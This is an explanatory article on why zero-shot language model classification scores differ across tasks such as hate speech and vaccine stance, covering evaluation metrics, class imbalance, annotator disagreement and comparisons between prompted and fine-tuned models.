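# Why zero-shot language model accuracy varies between classification tasks, from hate speech to vaccine stance

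## What does a zero-shot accuracy score measure?

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, complaint or no complaint, and for or against a policy. For a long time, the usual way to automate it was supervised learning, in which people label thousands of texts by hand and a program learns from those examples how to sort the rest. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples. A researcher describes the categories in ordinary words to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the model picks one for each text. Social scientists, who often have far more text than anyone can read, have adopted this method quickly.

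*Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, on six collections of social media posts that people had labelled. With the same style of prompt, the model's answers matched the human labels on 89% of posts when the task was to decide whether a tweet contained a complaint, and on 59% when the task was to decide whether a reply supported, denied, queried or commented on a rumour. Because of how such scores are produced, these two percentages alone do not show that the model is good at complaints and bad at rumours, though that may be true.

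### From a text to a scored answer

Hate speech detection usually has two classes, hateful and not hateful. An invented example of a tweet to classify is "Another woman who can't park. Licences should be for men only." Vaccine stance detection usually has three classes, pro, anti and neutral. Stance is the author's attitude towards a particular thing, called the stance target, which here is vaccination. An invented example is "Second jab done. Sore arm, no regrets."

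The researcher first writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. Mu and colleagues' prompts contained an instruction, a constraint telling the model to reply only with one of the label names, and the tweet. Some also included a description of each label. For vaccine stance, "pro vaccine" covered positive opinions of vaccination, "anti vaccine" covered negative ones, and "neutral" covered news about vaccines, questions, and tweets with no clear opinion.

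Nothing in the model changes during this step. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a test of whether written-out reasoning helps with classification, has the usual formal statement. For a text $x$, an instruction $q$ and a set of labels $L$, the predicted label is

$$\hat{\ell} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\ell \in L}\; p_\theta(\ell \mid q, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's fixed parameters, and $\hat{\ell}$ is the label with the highest probability given the instruction and the text. Some researchers compare the label probabilities directly. Aarab (2026) did this in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 English datasets, by giving language models each task as a multiple-choice question and taking the most probable option. Others, including Mu and colleagues, let the model write a reply and then match it to a label name.

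Researchers also need rules for matching a model's replies to the categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories, puts each reply in lower case, compares it with the sixteen names, and counts any reply that names no category as an error. These rules can change the score. Suppose a model declines to answer on 5 texts out of 100 and gets 80 of the other 95 right. Its accuracy is 80% if refusals count as errors and 84% if the researcher drops them.

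The last step is to compare the model's label for each text with the label a person gave it, and count the matches over the whole test set. The score depends on the prompt and the matching rule as well as the model. When Mu and colleagues moved the same basic instruction from after the tweet to before it, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on vaccine stance rose from 65.5% to 72.4%.

### The formulas

Suppose there are $N$ texts and $k$ classes. For class $i$, let $c_i$ be the number of texts that the model put there correctly, $b_i$ the number it put there altogether, and $r_i$ the number whose reference label is $i$. Then

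$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{c_i}{b_i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{c_i}{r_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the precision for class $i$ and $R_i$ its recall. For vaccine stance, precision on "anti" is the share of the model's anti tweets that the annotators also marked anti. Recall on "anti" is the share of the annotators' anti tweets that the model caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes:

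$$F1_i = \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} = \frac{2c_i}{b_i+r_i}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i F1_i$$

A class of 50 tweets therefore counts as much in macro F1 as a class of 5,000. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use under the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Scores from the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5, and it is often hard to tell which one a paper used. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that fewer than a quarter of 42 overview papers from classification competitions gave a formula for the metric.

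Two more measures come from the study of human annotators, and both correct for luck. Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement $A_o$, which for a model and a set of reference labels is just the accuracy. It then subtracts the agreement $A_e$ that two labellers would reach if each kept to their own class proportions but ignored the texts:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{N}\cdot\frac{r_i}{N}$$

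*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and kappa is $(0.70 - 0.54)/(1 - 0.54)$, or about 0.35.

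Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement ($\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$). It works with any number of annotators and with gaps in the data. For unordered classes, *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of labels for audio recordings, gives a formula whose two parts come to

$$D_o = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c o_{cc}, \qquad D_e = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{n_c}{n}\right)^2\right)$$

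where $n$ is the number of labels on all texts that have at least two, and $n_c$ is how many of those labels are $c$. With two annotators, $o_{cc}$ is twice the number of texts that both put in class $c$. (With more annotators the pairs get fractional weights, so that each label still counts once.) In an example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers label ten items 0 or 1. They use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. They agree on six items, five of them as 0 and one as 1, so $D_o = 0.4$, $D_e \approx 0.442$ and $\alpha \approx 0.095$. Six out of ten sounds like moderate agreement, but here it is hardly better than guessing.

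### A program that always gives the same answer

The choice of measure matters most when one class is much larger than the others. In *Automatic Identification and Classification of Bragging in Social Media*, Jin, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2022) labelled 6,696 tweets, 781 as bragging and 5,915 as not bragging. A program that answered "not bragging" every time would be right on 5,915 of them, an accuracy of 88.3%.

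A classifier that always answers "not bragging" has an F1 of $2 \times 5915/(6696 + 5915) = 0.938$ for that class and 0 for "bragging", so its macro-F1 is the average, 0.469. Its kappa is 0 because its accuracy, 88.3%, equals chance agreement, and its alpha is about −0.06.

Real models can score close to this program. Mu and colleagues also tested LLaMA-OA, an open model with 30 billion parameters. With label descriptions in the prompt, it reached 88.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.482 on the bragging tweets, while GPT-3.5-turbo reached 84.9% and 0.674 with the same prompt. LLaMA-OA had the higher accuracy but barely separated the two classes. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to predict the majority class, which is consistent with these scores.

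In the rumour dataset, 3,685 of the 5,568 replies are plain comments, so a program that always answers "comment" gets 66% accuracy, which is more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 59%. But that program's macro-F1 would be about 0.20, while the model's was 0.457. The model could therefore tell the types of reply apart to some extent, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

The same effect appears when human coders are compared with each other. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three human coders relabel texts from 14 political science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

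### Comparing scores across tasks

Aarab adopted macro-F1 as the main metric to make results comparable across datasets with 2 to 77 classes, but it only partly does so. Opitz shows that random guessing can reach a macro-F1 of at most $1/k$ with $k$ classes, which is 0.50 for two classes, 0.33 for three and about 0.013 for 77. A macro-F1 of 0.50 is therefore what a coin toss could give on a balanced hate speech test, but it is clearly better than guessing on vaccine stance.

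Class balance also still gets in. Take a classifier that is right on 80% of the texts in each class, whatever the dataset, and run it on two sets of tweets:

| Classifier and test set | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not bragging"; 11.7% of tweets are bragging | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Right on 80% of each class; 11.7% are bragging | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Right on 80% of each class; 50% are bragging | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

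The classifier in the last two rows makes each kind of error at the same rate in both. Its macro-F1 differs by 12 points because the first of these sets has many "not bragging" tweets, which produce many false alarms and so lower precision on the rare class. Macro recall, the average of recall over the classes, would be 0.80 in both rows. Of the common metrics Opitz examines, only macro recall is unaffected by class proportions, though its chance level still depends on the number of classes.

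Systems can rank differently on the same task depending on the metric. When Opitz rescored a 2017 competition on the sentiment of tweets, the system in fifth place by the official metric (macro recall) had the highest accuracy of the top eight. So if a table reports 0.75 accuracy on one task and 0.68 macro-F1 on another, readers can conclude almost nothing about which task the model does better on.

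Comparing two systems on the same test set with the same metric is safer, so many studies run a fine-tuned model alongside the zero-shot one. The fine-tuned model is usually a small language model such as BERT, trained further on labelled examples of the task. Mu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to train and tune BERT-large and kept 20% for testing. On hate speech, BERT-large had a macro-F1 of 0.812, against 0.721 for GPT-3.5-turbo with label descriptions. On vaccine stance, the figures were 0.813 and 0.737. These gaps of about nine and eight points are more informative than any of the scores alone, because both models in each comparison were tested on the same classes in the same proportions.

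The fine-tuned model has an advantage over the zero-shot model that doesn't entirely reflect skill. For hate speech, it trained on about ten thousand tweets whose labels came from the same source as the test labels, so it could learn those annotators' habits, while the zero-shot model had only the prompt.

### Whose labels?

Each of these measures partly reflects those habits. The hate speech data in that comparison come from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Waseem and Hovy drew up eleven criteria, such as using a sexist or racial slur or negatively stereotyping a minority, and labelled the tweets themselves. One outside annotator, a student of gender studies, then reviewed their labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but they differed over cases such as a tweet complaining about lemon tarts on an Australian cooking show, which the two researchers had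 marked as sexist and the reviewer had not.

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had anti-racism and feminist activists, and separately crowd workers, label tweets from the same pool as the first study. On the 2,876 tweets labeled in both studies, the average kappa between old and new labels was only 0.14. Most disagreements were over tweets that the first study had labeled hateful and the new annotators had not. Only 96 of the 2,876 tweets had a hateful label in the first study, and kappa is unstable when one class is so rare, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a model that agreed perfectly with the activists would have lost accuracy when scored against the original labels.

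Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model's answer differs from the reference label, the model may be wrong, the annotator may be wrong, or the text and coding rules may allow both answers. An accuracy score counts all three cases as model errors. Mu and colleagues manually checked tweets that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong under every wording of the label names, and traced some of these errors to incorrect or disputable reference labels, though they give no count. Where such labels are common, even a perfect classifier cannot reach 100%, a limit known as the label-noise ceiling. The annotators may also have worked from a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules, while the prompt contains only part of it.

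Agreement among annotators does not show that their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers can agree because they share a prejudice, and both be wrong. A model with the same prejudice would score well against their labels.

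## How much does accuracy vary from task to task?

Mu and colleagues ran one of the first studies to put hate speech and vaccine stance side by side, with the same models and the same style of prompt. On each of the six tasks they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA-OA four kinds of prompt. Besides the bare instruction and the prompt with label descriptions, which they took from the paper behind each dataset, they tried adding one labelled example per class, and naming the paper to see whether the model could recall it. (Prompts with labelled examples are not zero-shot as defined here, though Mu and colleagues count them because nothing in the model changes.)

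Besides BERT-large, they trained logistic regression on word counts, a much older method that ignores the order of the words in a tweet. The table gives accuracy in percent, then macro-F1. The GPT-3.5 column shows results for the prompt with descriptions, which was its best prompt on four of the six tasks.

| Task (classes) | GPT-3.5, no training | BERT-large, fine-tuned | Word counts, trained | GPT-3.5 minus BERT, in points |
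|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints (2) | 89.0 / 0.880 | 89.4 / 0.886 | 81.4 / 0.797 | −0.4 / −0.6 |
| Bragging (2) | 84.9 / 0.674 | 91.3 / 0.761 | 88.6 / 0.588 | −6.4 / −8.7 |
| Hate speech (2) | 76.9 / 0.721 | 84.5 / 0.812 | 83.2 / 0.792 | −7.6 / −9.1 |
| Vaccine stance (3) | 73.3 / 0.737 | 81.5 / 0.813 | 72.8 / 0.731 | −8.2 / −7.6 |
| Sarcasm (2) | 61.3 / 0.579 | 78.9 / 0.584 | 76.1 / 0.535 | −17.6 / −0.5 |
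| Rumour stance (4) | 59.2 / 0.457 | 73.2 / 0.482 | 68.5 / 0.409 | −14.0 / −2.5 |

Scores on hate speech and vaccine stance are close. GPT-3.5 is 3.6 points more accurate on hate speech, but its macro-F1 is 1.6 points higher on vaccine stance. LLaMA-OA's scores with the same prompt are also close, at 75.5% and 73.7%. Other tasks differ much more, with a 30-point accuracy gap between complaints and rumour stance.

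A similar score is easier to reach on hate speech than on vaccine stance, though. Always answering "not offensive" is right on 68% of the hate speech tweets, while always answering "neutral" is right on only 36% of the vaccine tweets. If GPT-3.5 used each label about as often as the annotators did, its kappa would be roughly 0.47 on hate speech and 0.60 on vaccine stance, which would make it clearly better at vaccine stance.

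The ranking of the tasks by accuracy also depends on the prompt. Complaints came first and rumour stance last under every prompt, but the order of the four tasks between them changed. Accuracy on sarcasm varied most, from 52.8% when the prompt named the source paper to 74.3% with a bare instruction after the tweet. GPT-3.5 was nine points more accurate on sarcasm than on vaccine stance with that bare instruction, but twelve points less accurate when the prompt included label descriptions.

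### An entry that doesn't add up

One hate speech result would not fit this pattern. Mu and colleagues list an accuracy of 72.9% and a macro-F1 of 0.770 for the prompt that places the bare instruction after the tweet. That would be GPT-3.5's best hate speech macro-F1 by almost five points, and would put hate speech eleven points above vaccine stance under the same prompt.

But with two classes, macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy as long as every reply matches one of the labels. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the numbers of correct answers in the two classes and $e$ the number of errors. Each error is a false alarm for one class and a miss for the other, so it counts once against each:

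$$F1_i = \frac{c_i}{c_i + e/2}$$

This curve flattens as $c_i$ grows, so the average of its values at $c_1$ and $c_2$ cannot be higher than its value at the midpoint, $(c_1+c_2)/2$. That value is the accuracy, $(c_1+c_2)/(c_1+c_2+e)$.

The argument doesn't hold if some replies match neither label, because such a reply is a miss for one class but not a false alarm for the other. To explain the entry, though, about a tenth or more of all replies would have to match neither label. That is a lot, given that Mu and colleagues found that telling the model to reply only with a label name worked well against evasive answers. They might have used the other formula called macro-F1, or the entry may be a misprint. Their paper also gives GPT-3.5's best sarcasm macro-F1 as 0.621 in the text but 0.658 in the table. The hate speech entry is the same in the preprint and the conference version, so comparing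 them doesn't settle the question. It is safest to leave the entry out.

### Hard for any classifier, or hard without training?

A low zero-shot score can mean that the task is hard for everyone, or only for a model that hasn't seen how these annotators label. Subtracting BERT's score from the zero-shot score helps distinguish the two cases.

Rumour stance is hard for both GPT-3.5 and trained BERT. BERT's macro-F1 is only 0.482, 2.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's. Sarcasm is similar, while complaints are easy for both models. Training makes a bigger difference on hate speech, bragging and vaccine stance, where BERT scores eight or nine points higher than GPT-3.5.

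The ranking of tasks is nearly reversed when the gap between BERT and GPT-3.5 is measured by accuracy. Sarcasm and rumour stance then have the largest gaps, mostly because their classes are unbalanced. In the sarcasm data, 78.1% of tweets are not sarcastic, and BERT's accuracy is 78.9%. BERT learned how common each label is from its training data, but GPT-3.5's prompt did not include this information. Knowing the label frequencies raises accuracy a good deal but does little to help a model detect sarcasm, so the macro-F1 gap is the better guide here.

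The subtraction treats the trained model's score as a measure of how hard the task is, but a trained model can also do badly because it had too few examples. The rumour data contain only 415 replies that deny a rumour, and after Mu and colleagues set aside tweets for testing and tuning, BERT had about 250 of these denials to learn from.

### How a word counter beat GPT-3.5

The most surprising result in the table is on hate speech, where the word-count model got 83.2% and GPT-3.5 got 76.9%. Hate speech is the only one of the six tasks where the word-count model beat GPT-3.5 on both measures.

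A model that ignores word order is unlikely to understand hate speech better than GPT-3.5 does, but like BERT, it could pick up the annotators' habits from the training tweets by learning which words go with the label "offensive". If Waseem and Hovy marked enough tweets like the one about lemon tarts as sexist, the model would learn that mentions of the cooking show predict the label. GPT-3.5 couldn't learn this because it was given only a description of offensive language.

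BERT's scores show the same pattern. BERT beats the word counter by 17 points of macro-F1 on bragging and 8 on vaccine stance, but by only 2 on hate speech. So nearly everything BERT could learn from these hate speech labels was available from the words alone. The gap on hate speech is probably small partly because there was more data to learn from. The hate speech set is the largest of the six, with six times as many tweets as the vaccine set.

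*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which compares methods for sorting attacks by type, gives a cleaner example of learned labelling habits. On bombings, which have giveaway words such as "explosion" and "detonated", Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a zero-shot F1 of 0.95, about the same as the fine-tuned models. On the category "Unknown", three zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while two fine-tuned ones reached 0.61 and 0.65. The coders used "Unknown" for whatever they decided didn't fit elsewhere. The label alone doesn't show where they drew that line, but a model can learn it from examples.

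GPT-3.5 could recognise hate speech when given other labels. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) asked it only whether each text was hateful, and its accuracy and F1 were between 80% and 90%. They used HateCheck, a test set written specifically to probe hate speech detectors.

### Two broader studies of early models

Six tasks are too few to say much about how accuracy varies in general. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 models on 25 benchmarks. Twenty were classification or similar labelling tasks, and five involved writing text. They used at most 500 items per task and averaged each score over five wordings of the prompt.

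The best model for each task had a macro-F1 ranging from 0.774 for detecting misinformation in news headlines to about 0.32 for sorting implicit hate speech into six types. (Scores were even lower for extracting the details of events from documents, but that task is closer to filling in a form than to classification.) On misinformation, the best model's kappa with the reference labels was 0.55, slightly above the 0.51 that the dataset's makers had reported between human annotators. Agreement was poor on five of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues computed kappa.

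They found no sign that the field of study mattered. Psychology had both a strong task (emotion, 0.708) and a weak one (empathy, 0.359). Their explanation is that models do well when the labels have everyday meanings, such as "anger", or when there is a fact to check, and badly when experts have defined the categories in subtle ways of their own. That fits most of the scores, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

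Accuracy in this study was 0.323 for hate speech and 0.760 for stance, a gap of 44 points. (A second table in the paper gives 0.720 for stance.) This is far from Mu and colleagues' result, mainly because the hate speech task was different. Mu and colleagues asked whether a tweet was offensive, while Ziems and colleagues asked which of six kinds of implicit hate a text belonged to, with labels such as "white grievance". When the models got this wrong, they tended to choose the more familiar label "stereotype".

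The stance task also shows how the subtraction from the previous section can go wrong. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, for each task. On stance it scored 0.361, barely above the 0.333 expected from guessing. The fine-tuning probably failed on that dataset, so the comparison is not good evidence that training makes stance harder to classify.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Reproduce Human-Generated Labels?*, found much less variation between tasks. They had ChatGPT relabel five datasets, including stance, hate speech, sentiment and bot detection, and it matched the human labels 60.9% of the time on average. It did best on sentiment, at 64.9%, and the other four datasets averaged about 60%. Accuracy varied more between labels within a dataset than between datasets.

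### Did newer models close the gaps?

All of these models are now several generations old. The most direct test of what has changed is Ibrahim and Zaki's *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). They mainly studied a new kind of model that returns only a choice and its probabilities, but for comparison they also ran 19 general language models from 2026, including models from the GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini families. They reused 18 of the classification tasks from Ziems and colleagues, with the same test items and nearly the same prompts.

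The table compares the best general model of each year on ten of those tasks, by macro-F1, with the fine-tuned RoBERTa of 2023.

| Task (classes) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Best zero-shot, 2023 | Best zero-shot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language (4) | 0.992 | 0.623 | 0.925 |
| Misinformation (2) | 0.816 | 0.774 | 0.839 |
| Political leaning of articles (3) | 0.851 | 0.515 | 0.826 |
| Stance (3) | 0.361 | 0.760 | 0.758 |
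| Toxicity in conversations (2) | 0.646 | 0.554 | 0.630 |
| Emotion (6) | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.619 |
| Indian English dialect features (23) | 0.030 | 0.329 | 0.598 |
| Implicit hate (6) | 0.625 | 0.323 | 0.597 |
| Empathy (3) | 0.716 | 0.359 | 0.314 |
| Film character types (114) | none | 0.449 | 0.262 |

Over all 18 tasks, the average of these best scores rose from 0.55 to 0.67. The gap between the best and worst task grew from 45 points to 66, entirely because scores fell on empathy and film character types. On the other 16 tasks, the best scores ran from 0.32 to 0.77 in 2023 and from 0.60 to 0.93 in 2026, so the range narrowed from 45 points to 33. Implicit hate and dialect features, the two lowest-scoring tasks in 2023, each gained 27 points. The gap between stance and implicit hate fell from 44 points to 16.

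Newer models raised the average and narrowed the spread on most tasks, but a couple of tasks remained far behind. The exact sizes of these changes should be treated with some caution. Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the scores inflates the result a little more than picking the best of 13. Ibrahim and Zaki also used one wording of each prompt, while Ziems and colleagues averaged over five. Some of the 2023 scores were also strangely low. GPT-4 scored 0.037 on implicit hate, where random guessing scores 0.167, which looks more like a failure of the prompt or the answer matching than a measure of difficulty. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from models that follow instructions more reliably.

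The film character task deserves little weight, because it has 114 test items and just as many possible answers. The empathy task is a very clear case of a task that is hard only without training. Models grade the empathy in replies on an online mental health forum into three levels, and all 19 scored between 0.206 and 0.314, below the 0.333 expected from guessing. RoBERTa reached 0.716 after training, so the labels can be learned, but three years of progress did not help the models that had only the prompt.

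Fine-tuned RoBERTa beat the best zero-shot model on 12 of 17 tasks in 2023 but on only 9 in 2026, and its lead was under three points on four of those nine.

Green, Shea and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance*, found the same uneven progress across categories within a single task. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o sort 560 YouTube and Twitter comments by how the writer objects to someone else's post. When the prompt defined each category and gave one example of it, F1 on physical threats rose with each version, from 0.714 to 0.833 to 0.895, but F1 on "moral corruption" fell from 0.500 to 0.480 to 0.364. With a different prompt, "moral corruption" improved instead, so the decline isn't solid evidence that newer versions are worse at it. Still, no version scored above 0.50 on that category with any prompt, while every version identified physical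 threats reasonably well.

All these comparisons use public datasets old enough that the models may have seen them in training. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, avoided this by collecting new German news articles and having people make 36,320 coding decisions on them. Their three tasks, in order of difficulty, were to decide whether a text is political, which issue it covers, and what stance it takes towards climate policies and movements. Small, cheap models did well enough on the first two. On stance, general models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better, provided they had suitable instructions. So a harder task doesn't always favour the smaller, specialised model, though Puschmann and Meyer's had only a few examples to learn from, whereas Mu and colleagues' BERT had thousands.

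### Models differ little, datasets differ a lot

By 2026, the choice of model mattered much less than the task. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several that fit on a laptop, on 34 political science tasks. The average scores of the four strongest models were within 0.021 of each other, but the best score on each task ranged from 0.455, for finding populist rhetoric in Italian party manifestos, to 0.974, for judging whether one statement about a political event follows from another.

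For two-class tasks, Hilbig's main score is the F1 of the positive class alone, which tends to be low when that class is rare. On the populism task, the best model labeled 90.4% of sentences correctly but had an F1 of only 0.455. Hilbig also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the model's labels match the reference labels, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. For the top model on each task, it ranges from 0.39 to 0.96, a spread that class balance alone can't produce.

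Task complexity accounts for some of the variation. The best commercial model averaged 0.740 on tasks with few labels and short instructions, and 0.605 on tasks with at least eight labels in actual use or several answers per text. The selection of texts can matter too. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a test on 37 annotation tasks, left out every text on which annotators disagreed, which should raise scores.

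Accuracy varies much more within types of task than between them. Hilbig sorted the 34 tasks into five types, and the average best score ranged from 0.59 for issues and topics to 0.77 for position and tone. Within one type, the best score was 0.954 for stance towards Brett Kavanaugh, the US Supreme Court justice, and 0.568 for stance towards content moderation. The Kavanaugh task has two classes and the moderation task has three, which explains some of the difference, but the best score for stance towards Donald Trump, which also has three classes, was 0.804.

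Scores vary almost as much among the tasks closest to hate speech, and the number of classes can't be the reason, because each task has two. Hilbig's benchmark has three datasets of political tweets labelled for incivility, one for impoliteness and one of Spanish protest tweets labelled for toxicity. The best scores on the first four were between 0.563 and 0.682. The best score on the Spanish tweets was 0.894, from Gemma 4 26B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

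## Why does the same model do well on one hate speech dataset and badly on another?

The number of labels explains part of the spread in hate speech scores, but scores still differed widely between Hilbig's two-class tasks on uncivil and toxic tweets. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) held more constant by taking 3,901 English texts from each of three hate speech datasets, with the same share of hateful texts (68.16%) in each. They asked three small open models whether each text was hate speech. The table gives the models' macro-F1, in percent, when the prompt contained no definition of hate speech.

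| Dataset | Llama-3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 84.8 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 56.1 | 61.0 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 79.1 | 74.2 |

A program that always answered "hate speech" would score 40.5 on all three datasets. Mistral scores 23 points lower on Learning from the Worst than on Measuring Hate Speech. The number of classes, the class balance and the prompt are the same for both, which leaves the texts and their labels as possible causes.

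Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 was trained on HateCheck, which may have inflated its score on that dataset. Flan-T5 is the only one of the three models that they know was not trained on any of these datasets, and it also scores 11 to 13 points lower on Learning from the Worst than on the other two datasets.

### Written tests, trick questions and real posts

The three datasets were created in very different ways. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the texts in *HateCheck* by hand as a diagnostic test. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then chose 29 things a detector should get right. Eighteen are ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven are kinds of harmless text that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which contrasts with "I hate immigrants".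 Most texts come from templates with a gap for the group's name, and the average text is under nine words long.

HateCheck's labels are also unusually clear. Five annotators checked each text, and Röttger and colleagues dropped every template that produced any text for which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. A model can therefore do very well on HateCheck without having to classify borderline cases.

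Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) set out to collect hard texts for *Learning from the Worst*. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on eleven existing datasets, then had trained annotators write texts to fool it. They retrained the classifier on the new texts and repeated this for four rounds, ending with 41,255 texts. From the second round on, half of the texts were made by slightly editing another text to reverse its label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council".

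Templated text, which makes up most of HateCheck, was banned after the second round because a model quickly learns to classify it. The annotators were trying to fool RoBERTa, not Mistral, but a text that one model misclassifies because it relies on telltale words is likely to be harder for other models too.

Measuring Hate Speech consists of real comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. As *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes, about four workers from Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk rated each of roughly 50,000 comments on ten questions, such as whether it insults or dehumanises. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) gives the model that turns these answers into one score per comment:

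$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = h - (d + s + t_k)$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that a rater gives a comment the answer $k$ on one of the questions, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the next milder answer. The odds of the harsher answer rise with the comment's hatefulness, $h$, and fall as $d$, $t_k$ or $s$ increases. The term $d$ is larger for questions that few comments satisfy, $t_k$ is the extra step needed for that answer, and $s$ is the rater's severity. A severe rater in this model is one who is slow to call something hateful. Raising $s$ by 1 divides the odds by about 2.7. Separating out $s$ lets the researchers compare comments that different people rated.

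Measuring Hate Speech gives each comment a continuous score, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no label has to choose a cut-off. HateCheck's examples already have yes-or-no labels. A model can therefore lose points on Measuring Hate Speech because its own cut-off differs from the chosen one.

### Flagging too much or too little

Llama-3 often marks harmless texts as hate speech, while Mistral often misses hateful ones. Melis and colleagues broke the errors down by HateCheck's 29 tests. Here is the percentage of texts each model got wrong on some of those tests, averaged over the definitions of hate speech the researchers tried.

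| HateCheck test | Reference label | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting hate in order to reject it | not hateful | 93.8 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | not hateful | 70.7 | 5.3 | 48.3 |
| Abuse of an individual | not hateful | 62.1 | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | hateful | 5.2 | 39.0 | 18.0 |
| Implicit derogation | hateful | 4.6 | 42.5 | 28.9 |
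| Hate with spaces between the letters | hateful | 7.8 | 33.0 | 24.8 |

These tendencies help explain why Mistral does badly on Learning from the Worst. The dataset's annotators deliberately wrote disguised hate, and a model that rarely flags text will miss a lot of it. Llama-3 flags text readily and scores 16 points higher there.

The share of hateful texts in a dataset can change a classifier's score, and which of two classifiers scores higher, even when their error rates stay the same. Suppose one classifier flags 95% of hateful texts and 40% of harmless ones, and another flags 65% and 10%. When 68% of texts are hateful, as in Melis and colleagues' samples, the first has a macro-F1 of 0.80 and the second 0.72. When only 5% are hateful, the first drops to 0.47 and the second to 0.65.

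Hate is rare on real platforms, so researchers often collect it with keyword searches. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this skews the resulting datasets. A team that searches for slurs, for example, will find plenty of hate that contains them but miss much of the rest. They also cite a review in which 27 of 63 abusive language datasets came from Twitter.

Trained models can also do worse on a new dataset. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers did well when the same annotators had written the training and test texts, but much worse when the test texts came from annotators who hadn't written any of the training texts. So even within one project, a fine-tuned model partly learns the habits of the annotators who wrote its training texts.

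### What counts as hate speech

The datasets also use different definitions of hate speech. Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions from research papers, social media rules, official documents and two chatbots, and found 14 elements in them.

The four core elements are a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and the attribute for which the target is attacked, such as religion. Four more elaborate on these by listing the kinds of communication, the kinds of attack or the attributes, or by including people the speaker only believes to be in the group. The remaining six are harm to society, harm to individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to laws.

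In this scheme, the attribute separates hate speech from offensive language. "You make me sick" is offensive, but it becomes hate speech if the speaker is referring to the person's race or religion. Some studies don't keep the two apart. Waseem and Hovy looked for racism and sexism in their tweets, but Mu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether the same tweets were offensive.

Some hate speech datasets have a separate "offensive" label, and a model's score can depend on whether the test includes those texts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) dropped them when they tested models on existing datasets in *PersonaHate*. This cut a well-known set of tweets, collected by Davidson and colleagues in 2017, from 24,783 to 5,593. A model that calls every offensive tweet hateful would not be penalized for it on the reduced set, but on the full set it would wrongly flag the more than three quarters of tweets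 that are offensive but not hateful.

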